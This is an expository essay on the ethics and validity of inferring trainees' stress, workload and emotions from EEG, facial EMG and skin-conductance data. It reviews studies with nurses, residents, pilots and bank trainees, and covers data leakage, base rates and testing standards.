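# The ethics of inferring trainees' emotions and mental states from physiological data

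## What do these systems measure, and how does a signal become a score?

Some training systems record a trainee's brain activity, muscle activity or sweating and infer how stressed, attentive or overloaded the trainee is. Researchers have tried such systems on student nurses, junior doctors, air force pilots and people playing the part of a bank employee. A trainee here is any student, employee or recruit learning a task or profession under assessment. The output is a mental-state inference, a conclusion about an emotion, workload, attention or intention that nobody has observed directly.

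The ethical dispute is about how that conclusion may be used. An instructor who learns that a student was tense can talk it over with the student. An examiner might instead take marks off for the tension, even though the student may have had little say in wearing the sensor and no obvious way to show that the reading was wrong. Two European Union laws govern much of this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. The 2024 AI Act bans some uses of artificial intelligence and sets duties for others.

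In a hypothetical case, a nursing student wears a wristband and an EEG headband during a simulated cardiac arrest. Afterwards the student receives a report with the line "composure 41 out of 100", below the pass mark of 50. The parts of this case are plausible. In *Towards Exploring Stress Reactions in Teamwork using Multimodal Physiological Data*, Ronda-Carracao, Santos and colleagues put wristbands on nursing students who were treating a simulated patient with an allergic reaction, and looked for signs of stress in each phase of the exercise.

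### The three signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a great many neurons. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Source-level motion artifact suppression in wearable electrodes*, give a voltage range of 5 to 300 microvolts (millionths of a volt) and warn that body movement can overwhelm signals this weak. The standard layout has 19 electrodes at fixed positions, while a headband may have four, on the forehead and over the ears. Software then separates the signal into frequency bands, including theta (4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30).

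The headband's electrodes pick up more than brain activity. In *A Systematic Review of Techniques for Artifact Detection and Artifact Category Identification*, Arpaia, De Luca and colleagues (2025) list blinks, jaw muscles, head movements, slipping electrodes and mains interference as sources of error. Recordings from wearable sets are harder to clean than laboratory recordings, because the usual methods of separating brain signals from muscle signals compare many channels, and a headband has few. Eye movements are especially troublesome because their signal, which runs from 3 to 15 cycles a second according to *Optimizing EEG Signal Integrity*, overlaps the theta and alpha bands that analysts use to infer mental states. *Detection of Unfocused EEG Epochs by the Application of Machine Learning Algorithm* explains that sweat under an electrode also makes the voltage drift. The sweating that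 the student's wristband is meant to detect can therefore distort the headband's reading.

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles. To study emotion, researchers mostly place electrodes above the eyebrow, over the muscle that frowns, and on the cheek, over the muscle that smiles. Frowning-muscle activity tends to go with unpleasant feelings and smiling-muscle activity with pleasant ones. Other researchers place electrodes on the shoulder, where *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* treats tension as a sign of mental workload. Facial muscles lie close together, so an electrode over one can pick up activity from others. Sato and Kochiyama (2023), in *Crosstalk in Facial EMG and Its Reduction Using ICA*, asked 29 volunteers to frown, smile, chew and speak, and found that chewing and speaking both registered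 at the smile electrodes. Filtering reduced the effect. Speech could therefore distort the smile readings of a student who is calling out drug doses almost continuously during a resuscitation.

Skin conductance, also called electrodermal activity or galvanic skin response, is how easily the skin carries a small current, and it rises with sweating. Two electrodes on the skin are enough to measure it. The palm and fingers give the strongest signal, but Gamboa, Varandas and colleagues (2025), in *Electrodermal Activity Analysis at Different Body Locations*, point out that a hand sensor is a poor choice for someone who needs the hand for a task. A wristband leaves the hand free, but Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Interfaced Flexible Sensors for Continuous Monitoring*, note that wrist signals are often weaker or differently shaped. They also note that pain, exercise and heat raise skin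 conductance, as stress does, and that heavy sweating can push the reading close to its ceiling, so that later responses hardly show. Chest compressions are hard exercise, so a good part of what a wristband picks up during a cardiac arrest may be exertion.

These signals are not themselves emotions, so researchers usually relate them to emotion through two dimensions, arousal and valence. Arousal is how activated a person is, from drowsy to highly alert, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Skin conductance indicates only arousal, since a terrified student and an elated one both sweat. To estimate valence, a system needs another source, such as facial muscles, a camera or EEG. Composure is not one of these dimensions, so whoever designs a composure score has to decide what combination of the two, if any, the word means.

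### From recording to report

The first step is recording, which fails more often than a reader would guess from a finished score. In *Multimodal assessment of pilots’ affective states using psychophysiological sensor signals*, Lawrynczyk, Chaouachi and Lajoie (2017) recorded twelve pilots in a flight simulator with a wristband and a cockpit camera. They lost so much data to flat batteries, poor light and noise that their final analysis, which combined the two sources, covered only seven pilots.

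The next step is to remove artefacts, which are disturbances that did not come from the process of interest. Lawrynczyk and colleagues smoothed the skin-conductance trace because a sudden arm movement can look like a jump in stress. Huang and colleagues explain that when an artefact and the signal share the same frequencies, removing the artefact also removes some of the signal.

The system then compares what is left with a baseline, the person's own readings at rest. People differ a great deal here. Suppose the student's heart beats 120 times a minute during the arrest. If the resting rate is 60, that is a rise of 100 per cent; if it is 80, the rise is 50 per cent. A common alternative is the z-score,

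z = (x − m) / s,

where x is the reading, m the average of the readings and s their standard deviation, a measure of spread. The choice matters. If m is the student's own average over the whole session, z shows at which moments the student was most aroused, but it cannot show whether this student was more aroused than the next one. And a resting baseline is only as good as the rest. Readings taken just before an exam, from someone already dreading it, start high and make the later rise look small.

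Software extracts features from the corrected signal. These are summary numbers that a model can use. In skin conductance, they are often based on peaks, the quick rises that follow a stimulus by a few seconds. The minimum rise that counts as a peak is a convention. Ronda-Carracao and colleagues required at least 0.07 microsiemens (the unit of conductance), while the thresholds they cite as common are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. A lower threshold can produce more "stress peaks" from the same trace. For EEG, the features are mostly the strength of each frequency band at each electrode. In *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025) computed three band strengths and one ratio, beta / (alpha + theta), at each of 32 electrodes, then kept the ten most useful of the resulting 128 features.

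A model then learns to link features to states from recordings that someone has already labelled with a state. The meaning of the score therefore depends on who chose the labels and how.

One source of labels is self-report. In *E3Sense* (Anupkrishnan, Sayar and colleagues, 2026), 30 people watched educational videos while wearing EEG headbands, eye-tracking glasses and skin-conductance sensors, then rated their engagement in each segment on a five-level scale. A model trained on the resulting 450 labels estimates how a person would rate their own engagement, which depends on what that person means by "engaged".

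Another way to label the data is by task difficulty. Researchers make a task harder and label everything recorded during it "high workload". Van Weelden and colleagues trained their model on brain signals from six novice pilots who either changed speed in a simulated aircraft (low) or did so while also performing a listening and memory task (high). This method doesn't require a questionnaire, but it also doesn't check whether the pilot was actually struggling. The researchers acknowledge that their model may have learned to detect listening, or doing two things at once, instead of workload in general.

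The third source is an observer. An instructor can rate trainees during or after the exercise, or teachers can say beforehand which phases should be stressful. In the nursing study, Ronda-Carracao and colleagues interviewed five educators, who expected most of the stress when the patient reacted to the antibiotic. The researchers then used those expectations as the "ground truth" for checking the wristbands. This is a reasonable way to test whether a sensor responds at all, but a weak basis for judging an individual, because a student who stays calm in the frightening phase then looks like a measurement error.

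The obvious labels for a composure score would be instructors' ratings. If the system is trained on those, the student's score of 41 is an estimate, based on sweat and brain rhythms, of the rating an instructor would have given after watching the student.

The last step, from inferred state to printed number, looks trivial and isn't. In *E3Sense* the model produces a continuous value, which the software rounds to the nearest of the five levels. Two learners with almost identical readings can therefore land a level apart. Four of the recordings had no usable skin conductance, and the software filled the gap with the median from other participants, so those learners' estimates rested partly on strangers' bodies. Both are ordinary practice in research, where the interest is in averages. (On average the predictions came within one level of the learner's own rating 75.0% of the time, with each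 level weighted equally, against 63.0% for a rule that used no sensors and always guessed the most common answer.)

A student's report would not show these choices. A score of 41 might mean a 41 per cent probability that the student was calm, a rank above 41 per cent of earlier students, or a point on a scale that somebody devised. Somebody also has to choose the pass mark of 50, because no sensor supplies it. How much such inferences can reveal and whether they predict competence are separate questions.

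### Feedback, adjustment and scoring

A training provider can use the 41 in three ways. In feedback use, it shows the number to the student to help them learn, with no effect on marks or career. It can also pass the number to the simulator, which then makes the exercise easier or harder. In scoring use, it lets the number affect a mark, certificate, selection or job decision. The hardware and the model can be identical in all three.

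PREPARE, a simulation platform for training clinicians, uses physiological data for feedback. Its developers piloted it with seven emergency-medicine residents, doctors in specialist training, at an American academic centre. The residents wore wristbands while treating three simulated patients. Faculty members rated each step of the treatment, and the software calculated how far each resident's heart rate departed from baseline. At the debriefing, a screen showed the ratings alongside a plot of the physiological readings. Smaller departures seemed to go with better ratings, though the team judged this by eye because there were so few participants. The pilot was research, and the developers report no marks based on the sensor data. But they describe physiological data as a core performance measure, and after the pilot they began extending the platform to all the institution's specialist training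 programmes and its medical students' clinical placements. Feedback of this kind could easily become part of a trainee's assessment record.

The flight trainer that van Weelden and colleagues built is an example of adjustment. Fifteen Royal Netherlands Air Force pilots flew two-minute exercises in virtual reality, wearing an EEG cap under the headset. After each exercise, a model labelled the pilot's workload as low or high. The trainer made the next exercise one level harder if the label was low and one level easier if it was high, on a five-level scale from clear weather to fog with a false horizon. The trainer was a research prototype, and it used the label to choose the next exercise, not to grade the pilot. Compared with a fixed sequence from easy to hard, the adaptive sequence made no significant difference to flying performance, reported workload or engagement, although ten of the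 fifteen pilots preferred it once they knew what it did.

Adjusting the difficulty can still matter to a trainee. The model gave five of the pilots the same label every time, whatever the difficulty. Under the system's rules, a pilot who starts at level 3 and is always labeled "High" flies levels 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, while one who is always labeled "Low" flies 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. If the label is wrong, the first pilot misses practice in bad weather and the second gets little practice in anything else. Over a whole course, that could affect a trainee's result just as a deduction would.

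None of the real examples goes as far as scoring trainees, though Lawrynczyk and colleagues came closest to intending it. They worked at or with CAE, a company that makes flight simulators and trains pilots, and one of their three research questions was how to use such measurements as training assessment criteria. Their twelve participants, all recruited within the company, flew a 45-minute sequence of steep turns, landings and an aborted approach in an Airbus A310 simulator. The researchers plotted each pilot's arousal, inferred from skin conductance, against valence, inferred by software that classified facial expressions. They had considered using EMG for valence but judged that the electrodes took too long to fit for everyday training. They proposed that an instructor could use a trainee's position on the plot to decide whether to change the training or move on to harder tasks.

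The plot did not affect anyone's marks. An instructor rated every manoeuvre from 1 to 5 on deviations in airspeed, heading, altitude and similar measures, and the researchers compared the sensor data with those ratings. Six pilots flew better when their skin response was stronger, two flew worse, and the rest showed no relation. The two with the most flying hours fell at opposite extremes. The researchers found no statistical evidence for their scheme, though they thought the trend encouraging. I would put more weight on the two experienced pilots, because a rule that marked down high arousal would have lowered one pilot's score when that pilot was flying well.

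Crédit Agricole in Paris developed a virtual-reality scenario for internal training in which the trainee plays a bank employee facing an angry client, chooses among possible replies, and sees a grade in the headset at the end. Balti, Wade and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Mental States in Work Environment*, ran 87 people through it with four EEG electrodes on the forehead and temples. Participants then answered a questionnaire, and an algorithm used their answers to label their feelings about the experience "positive" or "negative". A model trained on about 60 of the participants predicted the labels of the other 25 from their EEG, and got 81.2% of the positive cases and 66.7% of the negative ones right.

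The scenario was a working training tool, while the EEG inference was research. The grade cannot have depended on that inference, because participants saw their grade before they filled in the questionnaire used to train the model. Now that the model is trained, a later version could calculate both in the same session, and the employer would decide whether the inference affected the grade.

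## How much can body and brain signals reveal about what a trainee feels or thinks?

A nursing student's wristband might record more sweating during a simulated cardiac arrest than before it. The cause could be fear, but it could also be several minutes of chest compressions, a warm room, surprise at an alarm, or excitement when the pulse came back. Sweating raises skin conductance whatever the cause, so a composure score is unreliable if it assumes that raised skin conductance means fear.

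Neuroscientists use the term reverse inference for working back from a bodily response to a mental state. It is a problem for brain recordings too. For decades researchers looked for each emotion in its own brain region, such as fear in the amygdala and disgust in the insula. According to *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, both regions take part in these emotions, but neither is necessary or sufficient for them. Amygdala activity on a scan is therefore not enough to tell whether someone is afraid.

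Bayes' rule gives the size of the problem. Write P(fear | signal) for the probability that a person is afraid, given that the signal has risen. Then

P(fear | signal) = P(signal | fear) × P(fear) / [P(signal | fear) × P(fear) + P(signal | no fear) × P(no fear)].

An experimenter who frightens volunteers and measures their sweat learns P(signal | fear), the probability that the signal rises when someone is afraid. The probability that someone is afraid when the signal rises, P(fear | signal), also depends on how common fear was to begin with and on how often the signal rises without it.

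In a hypothetical example, the student is afraid in 20 of 100 moments during the resuscitation. Skin conductance rises in 90% of the frightened moments, which makes 18, and exertion makes it rise in 60% of the other 80, which makes 48. Only 18 of the 66 rises, or 27%, coincide with fear. In a seated oral exam, the same student might be afraid just as often but have few other reasons to sweat, so that skin conductance rises in only 10% of the unafraid moments. Then 18 of the 26 rises, or 69%, coincide with fear. The sensor and the student's response to fear are the same in both settings, so a manufacturer's test of a wristband on seated volunteers shows little about how well it would work in a simulated emergency.

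### Does each emotion have its own bodily pattern?

Reverse inference would be fairly safe if every emotion left a pattern that nothing else left. According to the fingerprints hypothesis, as *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* explains it, each emotion category has a typical pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating. The pattern may vary from one occasion to the next, as a real fingerprint varies with pressure and moisture, but it should stay distinctive enough to identify the emotion.

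Siegel and colleagues (2018) statistically pooled many earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and found no one-to-one mapping between an emotion category and a specific pattern of autonomic response. In *Variation is the norm*, the psychologist Barrett counts four meta-analyses, covering hundreds of experiments, that found no consistent and specific bodily fingerprints for emotions. Barrett argues that the same emotion involves different responses on different occasions, even within one person, not that the responses are random. Barrett has a stake in the answer, having built a theory of emotion around this variation, but the pooled experiments came from across the field, and many of the researchers who ran them expected to find the opposite.

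Some evidence suggests that bodily states do vary with emotion. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, healthy older adults watched short video clips meant to evoke five emotions, and the researchers searched the physiological recordings for recurring bodily states without tying those states to particular clips in advance. The states occurred more often during some emotions than others. However, everyone watched the clips in the same order, so tiredness or another effect of the order may account for part of the result. Finding a state more often during sad clips also doesn't show that a reading can identify sadness in one person at one moment.

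Arousal and valence, the two dimensions from the previous section, hold up better. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* supports the distinction made there between signs of arousal and signs of valence, and adds pupil size to the signs of arousal.

In *Harassment in Medical Education*, a master's thesis at McGill University, Matin (2024) measured the skin conductance of 33 medical trainees as they witnessed staged harassment in a simulation. Their arousal rose significantly above their own baselines. But skin conductance did not predict whether or how a trainee would intervene, which is what an instructor would want to assess. Trainees who had already watched the course's training videos were more likely to intervene.

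### Why published accuracy figures run high

The high accuracy that developers report for EEG may not resolve these doubts. Two recent systems reached 97.70% and 92.35% on SEED, a public dataset in which 15 people watched film clips chosen to evoke positive, neutral or negative feelings. Such figures can be misleading because of leakage, which happens when information about the test data gets into the model's training.

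The most common data leak occurs when researchers with too few recordings cut each one into short segments, shuffle them, and use some for training and the rest for testing. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) points out that stretches of EEG recorded close together share slow drifts, electrode conditions and background brain state. A model can therefore match a test segment to nearby training segments from the same recording and copy their label without learning anything about emotion.

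Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, measured how much this raises accuracy. They used DEAP, another public EEG dataset, and trained a model to sort recordings into two levels of valence, where guessing would be right about half the time. With whole recordings, the model reached about 53%. When they cut each recording into six segments and shuffled them, so that segments of the same recording could land in both the training and test sets, accuracy rose above 90%. With 60 segments, it came close to 100%. When they kept all the segments of a recording in the same set, accuracy stayed at about 52% regardless of the number of segments.

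Researchers attached EEG sensors to a watermelon and gave the recordings random labels. Shuffling segments of the recordings inflated the score similarly. A second error, choosing the most useful features using the whole dataset before splitting it, added 17 percentage points to the watermelon's score.

Khan and colleagues also reviewed 101 published papers that used DEAP. Of these, 58 appeared to use segments shuffled in this way, and nearly 87% contained at least one of four such errors. The reviewers had to judge from written descriptions, some of them vague, so the exact count is open to dispute. Even if it were much lower, a training provider could not take a published accuracy figure at face value.

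Training systems also try to infer attention, and the same problem arises there. *CoupleFlow* (2026) examines models that use EEG to identify which speaker a listener is attending to. Their accuracy was 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points higher when they were tested on other segments of recordings they had been trained on. In one dataset, the EEG showed no timing relationship to the sound, so any accuracy the models achieved on it can only have come from how the researchers split the data.

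Data can also leak between training and test sets when both include the same people. EEG differs so much between individuals that a model can recognise who someone is, so *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) calls for tests on people who are absent from the training data. This is the only realistic test for a training provider, because every new intake consists of people the model was not trained on.

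One dataset in *See the Emotion* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains brain recordings of 42 people holding conversations designed to evoke anger, happiness, sadness, calmness or a neutral state, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The paper's best model identified the intended emotion in 77% of trials for people in its training data and 39% for eight new people. Eight other models scored between 30% and 39% on the same eight people. Because the participants were talking and showing emotion, the electrodes may also have picked up facial muscle activity, so 39% may overstate how much brain activity alone reveals.

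A second dataset showed almost no drop, from 69.7% to 69.2%. That result carries less weight, because the researchers held out only two people.

Even when a model is tested on new people, it can score well by recognising which video they are watching rather than what they feel. In SEED and similar datasets, everyone who watches a clip chosen to be sad gets the label "sad", whatever they felt. The new people watch the same clips, so a model that recognises a clip from the viewer's brain response can give the right label. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested three published models for this. In all three, they could identify the video a person had been watching, at six to fifteen times the rate of chance.

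Xu and Plataniotis then tested the models on new people, first with familiar videos and then with unfamiliar ones. On a choice between positive and negative, one model's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 61.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. They estimated a small bias in their test procedure by rerunning it with scrambled labels. After correcting for this bias, they found that accuracy fell by 2 to 44 percentage points across the models and datasets. They regard these losses as a lower bound because part of each model had already trained on all the videos.

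The lower figures are the relevant ones for a trainee in a simulated cardiac arrest, who is a new person facing a new stimulus. Even those figures may be too high. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* notes that researchers usually pick clips that separate the emotions as sharply as possible. Resuscitation exercises are not designed to make students feel one emotion at a time.

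### Workload and fatigue outside the laboratory task

Mental workload looks easier to infer, since the system only has to estimate how much effort a person is making. In *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested this under favourable conditions, building a separate EEG model for each participant. Participants first did a memory exercise in which a blue square moved around a grid. They said whether the square was in the same place as one step earlier in the easy version, and three steps earlier in the hard version. The models distinguished the two versions with about 99% accuracy.

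The researchers then used these models on people answering questions about charts. In the first experiment, eight people worked through 53 questions from an established test, and the EEG estimates did not differ significantly between easy, moderate and hard questions. A second experiment with 19 people also found no significant difference in the EEG estimates. This time the participants also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, and rated the moderate and hard questions as significantly more demanding than the easy ones.

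Yim and colleagues suggest that EEG may capture unconscious effort that people cannot report. This is possible, but the experiment had no independent measure of unconscious effort. A simpler explanation is that each model learned to distinguish two versions of a memory exercise, and the distinction didn't carry over to charts. The 99% accuracy may also be too high. The team cut the recordings into sliding windows before splitting the data for testing, which inflates accuracy unless neighbouring windows stay on the same side of the split.

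Self-reports are also an imperfect measure. In a preliminary study of ten students, Yim and colleagues found that workload ratings correlated more strongly with response time (0.69) than with accuracy (−0.35). So when a trainee says a task was hard and the headband indicates low effort, an assessor has no third measure to determine which is right.

Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, tested sensors outside the laboratory. Fourteen professional drivers worked in a train simulator, and six others drove a real train on a closed stretch of track in Saxony. Everyone drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a tiring memory task, and drove for another 15 minutes. Afterwards, the drivers' average rating of their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale had risen from 3.2 to 5.5 in the simulator and from 2.2 to 3.3 on the track.

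Two signals changed as the researchers had predicted, both in the simulator and on the track. Breathing slowed and heart rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats) rose, which fits a drop in arousal. The other signals gave no clear sign of fatigue. Blinks hardly changed. The team expected stronger theta activity at the front of the head, but it stayed level in the simulator and fell on the track. They also expected fewer skin-conductance peaks, but the average count on the track rose from 46 to 59.

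None of the statistical tests reached significance, which is unsurprising with so few drivers. No comparison group rested instead of doing the memory task, so the calmer heart activity and slower breathing may only show that people had settled in. In the second drive, the drivers felt sleepier but, on average, reacted faster to objects beside the track. Anyone designing a fatigue score would have to decide whether to measure the feeling of fatigue or the slower performance that is supposed to come with it.

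Vibration on the track also broke USB connections, and several sensors transmitting at once overloaded the Bluetooth link. The researchers got usable blink data from only three of the six drivers.

### Which inferences hold up best

Among the states inferred from physiological signals, arousal has the strongest evidence. Skin conductance responds to arousal reliably enough that Matin could detect a single upsetting event in a group of 33 trainees. But a high reading doesn't show what caused it, and physical exertion can produce a similar one.

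Fatigue and coarse workload (low versus high) come next, with more conditions. Heart rate variability and breathing are reasonable candidates for detecting fatigue over a long session. EEG can separate low from high workload on the task that supplied the calibration data, but Yim and colleagues' results give little reason to trust it on another task. Most of this evidence also concerns group averages, so a difference in the average of 14 drivers may be absent or reversed in an individual driver whose licence is at stake.

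Body and brain signals are much less reliable for identifying specific emotions. Based on the best result from Hu and colleagues, the system would misidentify a new person's emotion about six times out of ten.

Intentions are even harder to infer, because a system would have to recover the content of a thought. The closest evidence comes from attempts to decode words that people say silently to themselves. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026), simple classifiers were right 25% to 33% of the time even when they were trained and tested on the same person.

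Inferences of deception have the weakest support, because none of these signals responds specifically to lying. Suppose an examiner asks whether a trainee checked the label on a drug, and the trainee's skin conductance jumps as they say yes. The jump is evidence of arousal, which would occur in a liar who fears being caught, but also in an honest trainee who hears the question as an accusation.

### Would personal baselines and combined sensors help?

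Optimists have a reasonable reply to much of this doubt. People's signals differ enormously, so comparing a trainee's readings with their own earlier ones removes a large source of error. Using several sensors together may also separate states that look the same on one sensor.

The best evidence for personal calibration is that Hu and colleagues' model did about twice as well on people in its training data as on new people. One person's training and test trials can share the same electrode placement and background state, so leakage may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

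The gain is hard to achieve, however, because it requires labelled examples of each state from each trainee. To calibrate a detector of being overwhelmed, an instructor would have to overwhelm every trainee under controlled conditions and confirm that each one was in fact overwhelmed. Accuracy would still vary between trainees. In a near-identical version of Hu and colleagues' model, it ranged from 52.5% for one person to 92.5% for others, even though the training data included all of them.

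A resting baseline is much easier to collect but much less useful, because chest compressions and fear both push a reading above it. The variation within one person that Barrett describes is also a problem. If anger makes a trainee's heart race on one day but not on another, a longer record will contain the inconsistency without resolving it. Yim and colleagues' models were fully personalized, yet they still gave flat estimates on the new tasks.

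Adding a sensor can help if it measures another possible cause of the signal. During a resuscitation, a student's skin conductance is likely to rise even without fear, because of exertion or heat. A motion sensor that shows when the student is doing compressions would let the software discount those minutes, and a thermometer could do the same for heat. Adding a second measure of arousal, such as heart rate, helps less because exertion raises that too. Better algorithms can extract more from a recording, but they can't distinguish two states that leave identical traces from those traces alone.

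The engagement study from the previous section gives a sense of how much combining sensors helps in practice. The best of its five types of model beat a rule that used no sensors by 12 points in coming within one level of learners' own ratings. The simplest did about 5 points worse than that rule. When Anupkrishnan and colleagues reduced the task to engaged or not engaged, their best model scored 58.9 on a measure that balances misses against false alarms, compared with 49.0 for random guessing.

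The researchers also asked learners what they meant by "engagement" and gave the model a coded version of the answers. Among the 18 learners who supplied a definition, this raised the within-one-level score from 64.6% to 71.5%. The analysis was exploratory and the group small, but the result suggests that part of the error comes from the label and that asking people what they mean by it can reduce that error.

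Hu and colleagues trained a model on their conversation data and then applied it to the 15 people in SEED, who were watching film clips. Both the people and the situation were new to the model, but it still identified clips as positive, neutral or negative correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This result supports the optimists, because it shows that some of what the model learned applies to new people in a new situation, at least for broad differences in valence.

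### How often would a flag be right?

Suppose a better detector has 80% sensitivity, meaning it flags 80% of the trainees who are overwhelmed, and 80% specificity, meaning it correctly clears 80% of those who are not. Suppose also that it is used on 100 trainees, 10 of whom are overwhelmed.

The detector flags 8 of the 10 overwhelmed trainees and 18 (20%) of the other 90. Of the 26 trainees an instructor would see flagged, only 8, or about 31%, are overwhelmed. Overall, the detector classifies 80 of the 100 trainees correctly. A rule that never flagged anyone would classify 90 correctly, although it would miss everyone who needed help.

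The table repeats the calculation for 1,000 trainees, of whom 100 are overwhelmed, with better detectors.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 95% | 80% | 95 | 180 | 35% |
| 80% | 95% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 99% | 99% | 99 | 9 | 92% |

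Raising specificity alone doubles the share of flags that are correct, while raising sensitivity alone barely increases it, because the false flags come from the 900 trainees who were coping. Even with both at 95%, about one flag in three is wrong.

The same calculation can be applied to the bank's virtual-reality scenario, with 66.7% as the sensitivity to negative feelings and 81.2% as the specificity. If 10 trainees in 100 had negative feelings, the model would flag about 7 of them and about 17 of the others, so about 28% of its flags would be right.

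Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false alarms, but how much depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If 10 of 100 trainees are overwhelmed, and two detectors with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity make independent errors, both would flag 6.4 of the overwhelmed trainees and 3.6 of the other 90. This means 64% of the double flags would be right, compared with 31% of the flags from one detector, but more overwhelmed trainees would be missed. If the errors coincide completely, the second detector adds nothing and the figure stays at 31%. Detectors based on skin conductance and heart rate would fall somewhere in between during a resuscitation, because the same exertion can cause errors in both.

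Repeated testing makes a false flag more likely. A trainee who is never overwhelmed has a 20% chance of being falsely flagged in each exercise. Over ten exercises, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If every flag went into a trainee's file, almost every trainee would eventually have one on record.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the state is. The original detector's flags would be right 80% of the time in an exercise that overwhelms half the trainees, but only about 7.5% of the time in one that overwhelms 2 in 100. To know how far to trust the flags, a training provider would need another way of telling who was overwhelmed, both to estimate how common the state is in its exercise and to measure the detector's sensitivity and specificity.

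## Do inferred states make the assessment of trainees more accurate or fair?

Even if a detector identified without error which nursing students were overwhelmed during a simulated cardiac arrest, an examiner would still need to know whether overwhelmed students treat patients worse. Some overwhelmed students may still give the right drug at the right time, and some students may be calm because they haven't noticed that anything is wrong.

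### What a measure must show before it counts

Specialists in testing used to divide validity into three types: whether a test covers the subject, whether its scores track some outside result, and whether it measures the quality it claims to measure. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called this division fragmented and incomplete because it left out the social consequences of using a score. He proposed instead a single judgement about what a score means and what follows from acting on it. On this account, the validity of a wristband reading depends on how it is used, so a reading may be good enough to start a conversation after the exercise but far too weak to justify failing someone.

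Three American professional associations, including AERA and NCME, publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which they describe as the gold standard for guidance on testing. According to a summary by Buros, a centre that reviews tests, the chapter on fairness treats it as a basic part of validity at every stage of developing and using a test. In AERA's briefing on the *Standards*, Barbara Plake, who co-chaired the 2014 revision, listed "identifying and removing irrelevant sources of performance" among its aims. AERA and NCME say a joint committee is now revising the 2014 edition. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents asked for the new edition to cover AI and machine learning.

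Under these principles, a composure score has to meet four conditions. Composure has to be part of the competence being certified, or a sign of it. The score has to predict how the trainee performs later, with real patients or in a real aircraft. It has to add something to what an instructor already sees. And the consequences of using it have to be acceptable, including how trainees will change their behaviour once they know the score counts.

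Adding something is harder than it sounds. Let r₁ be the correlation between instructors' ratings and later performance, r₂ the correlation between the sensor score and later performance, and r₁₂ the correlation between the ratings and the sensor score. The share of the differences in later performance that the two together explain is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

Suppose instructors' ratings correlate 0.5 with later performance (r₁) and the sensor score correlates 0.3 with it (r₂). The ratings alone explain 0.5², or 25%, of the variance in later performance. If the sensor score is unrelated to the ratings, the two together explain 34%. If it correlates 0.6 with the ratings, the two together still explain 25%, so the sensor adds nothing even though it predicts later performance. A model trained to reproduce instructors' ratings is likely to be close to the second case.

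Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the competence being assessed, which testing specialists call construct-irrelevant variance. *Evaluating Emotional Response and Effort in Nautical Simulation Training Using Noninvasive Methods* (2025) used heart rate, facial expressions and questionnaires to follow the effort of 15 maritime students as they practised avoiding collisions by radar over several weeks. The researchers warn that some students' effort may have fallen only because they had got used to the simulator, which is hard to tell apart from learning. A student with more hours on that simulator could therefore look more competent at sea than one with fewer.

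More testing does not remove the error caused by lasting differences between students that are unrelated to composure, such as how readily each one sweats. Suppose composure scores in a class have a variance of 100, with 30 from real differences in composure, 40 from these irrelevant differences, and 30 from random error. Averaging ten sessions cuts the random part to 3 but leaves the 40 unchanged, so real composure accounts for 30/73 of the variance, or 41%. Even unlimited sessions could not raise that share above 30/70, or 43%. The averaged score would still be very consistent, because lasting differences of both kinds make up 70/73 of its variance, or 96%. A provider that checked only for consistency would therefore conclude that the score worked.

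### Skin conductance in residents and pilots

In *Physiological synchrony amongst medical residents during crisis management simulation training*, Patino Melo, Wallot and colleagues put wristbands on 29 residents working in nine teams on simulated emergencies lasting 10 to 20 minutes. They were looking for synchrony, meaning that team members' skin conductance follows similar patterns over time. Two emergency physicians watched the videos and rated each team's leader from 1 to 7 on leadership and communication.

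Teams with more synchrony during the exercise tended to have better-rated leaders (Kendall's tau = 0.535, p = 0.046). Leaving ties aside, this means that in about 77% of pairs of teams, the team with more synchrony had the better-rated leader.

The result is fragile. By the researchers' own calculation, a study with nine teams had only a 34% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and correlations found in such weak studies tend to be overestimates. Most of the leaders also scored near the top of the scale, with an average of 6.24, so small differences in rating decided their order. To show that the synchrony was real, the researchers compared each recording with a copy whose values they had shuffled in time. But shuffling also destroys the smoothness of each person's own trace, so a slow signal like skin conductance would probably show more synchrony than its shuffled copy even if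 the team members' responses were unrelated. The researchers considered comparing people from different teams, which would have been a better test, but their recordings were too few and too uneven in length.

Even a strong correlation would be of little use for marking. Synchrony is a property of the team, so it can't show which members did well. The rating came from the same session as the recording, and nobody followed the residents to see how they led later. The researchers offer three possible explanations: good leaders may increase a team's synchrony, a team that is already synchronized may be easier to lead, or the difficulty of the case may affect both.

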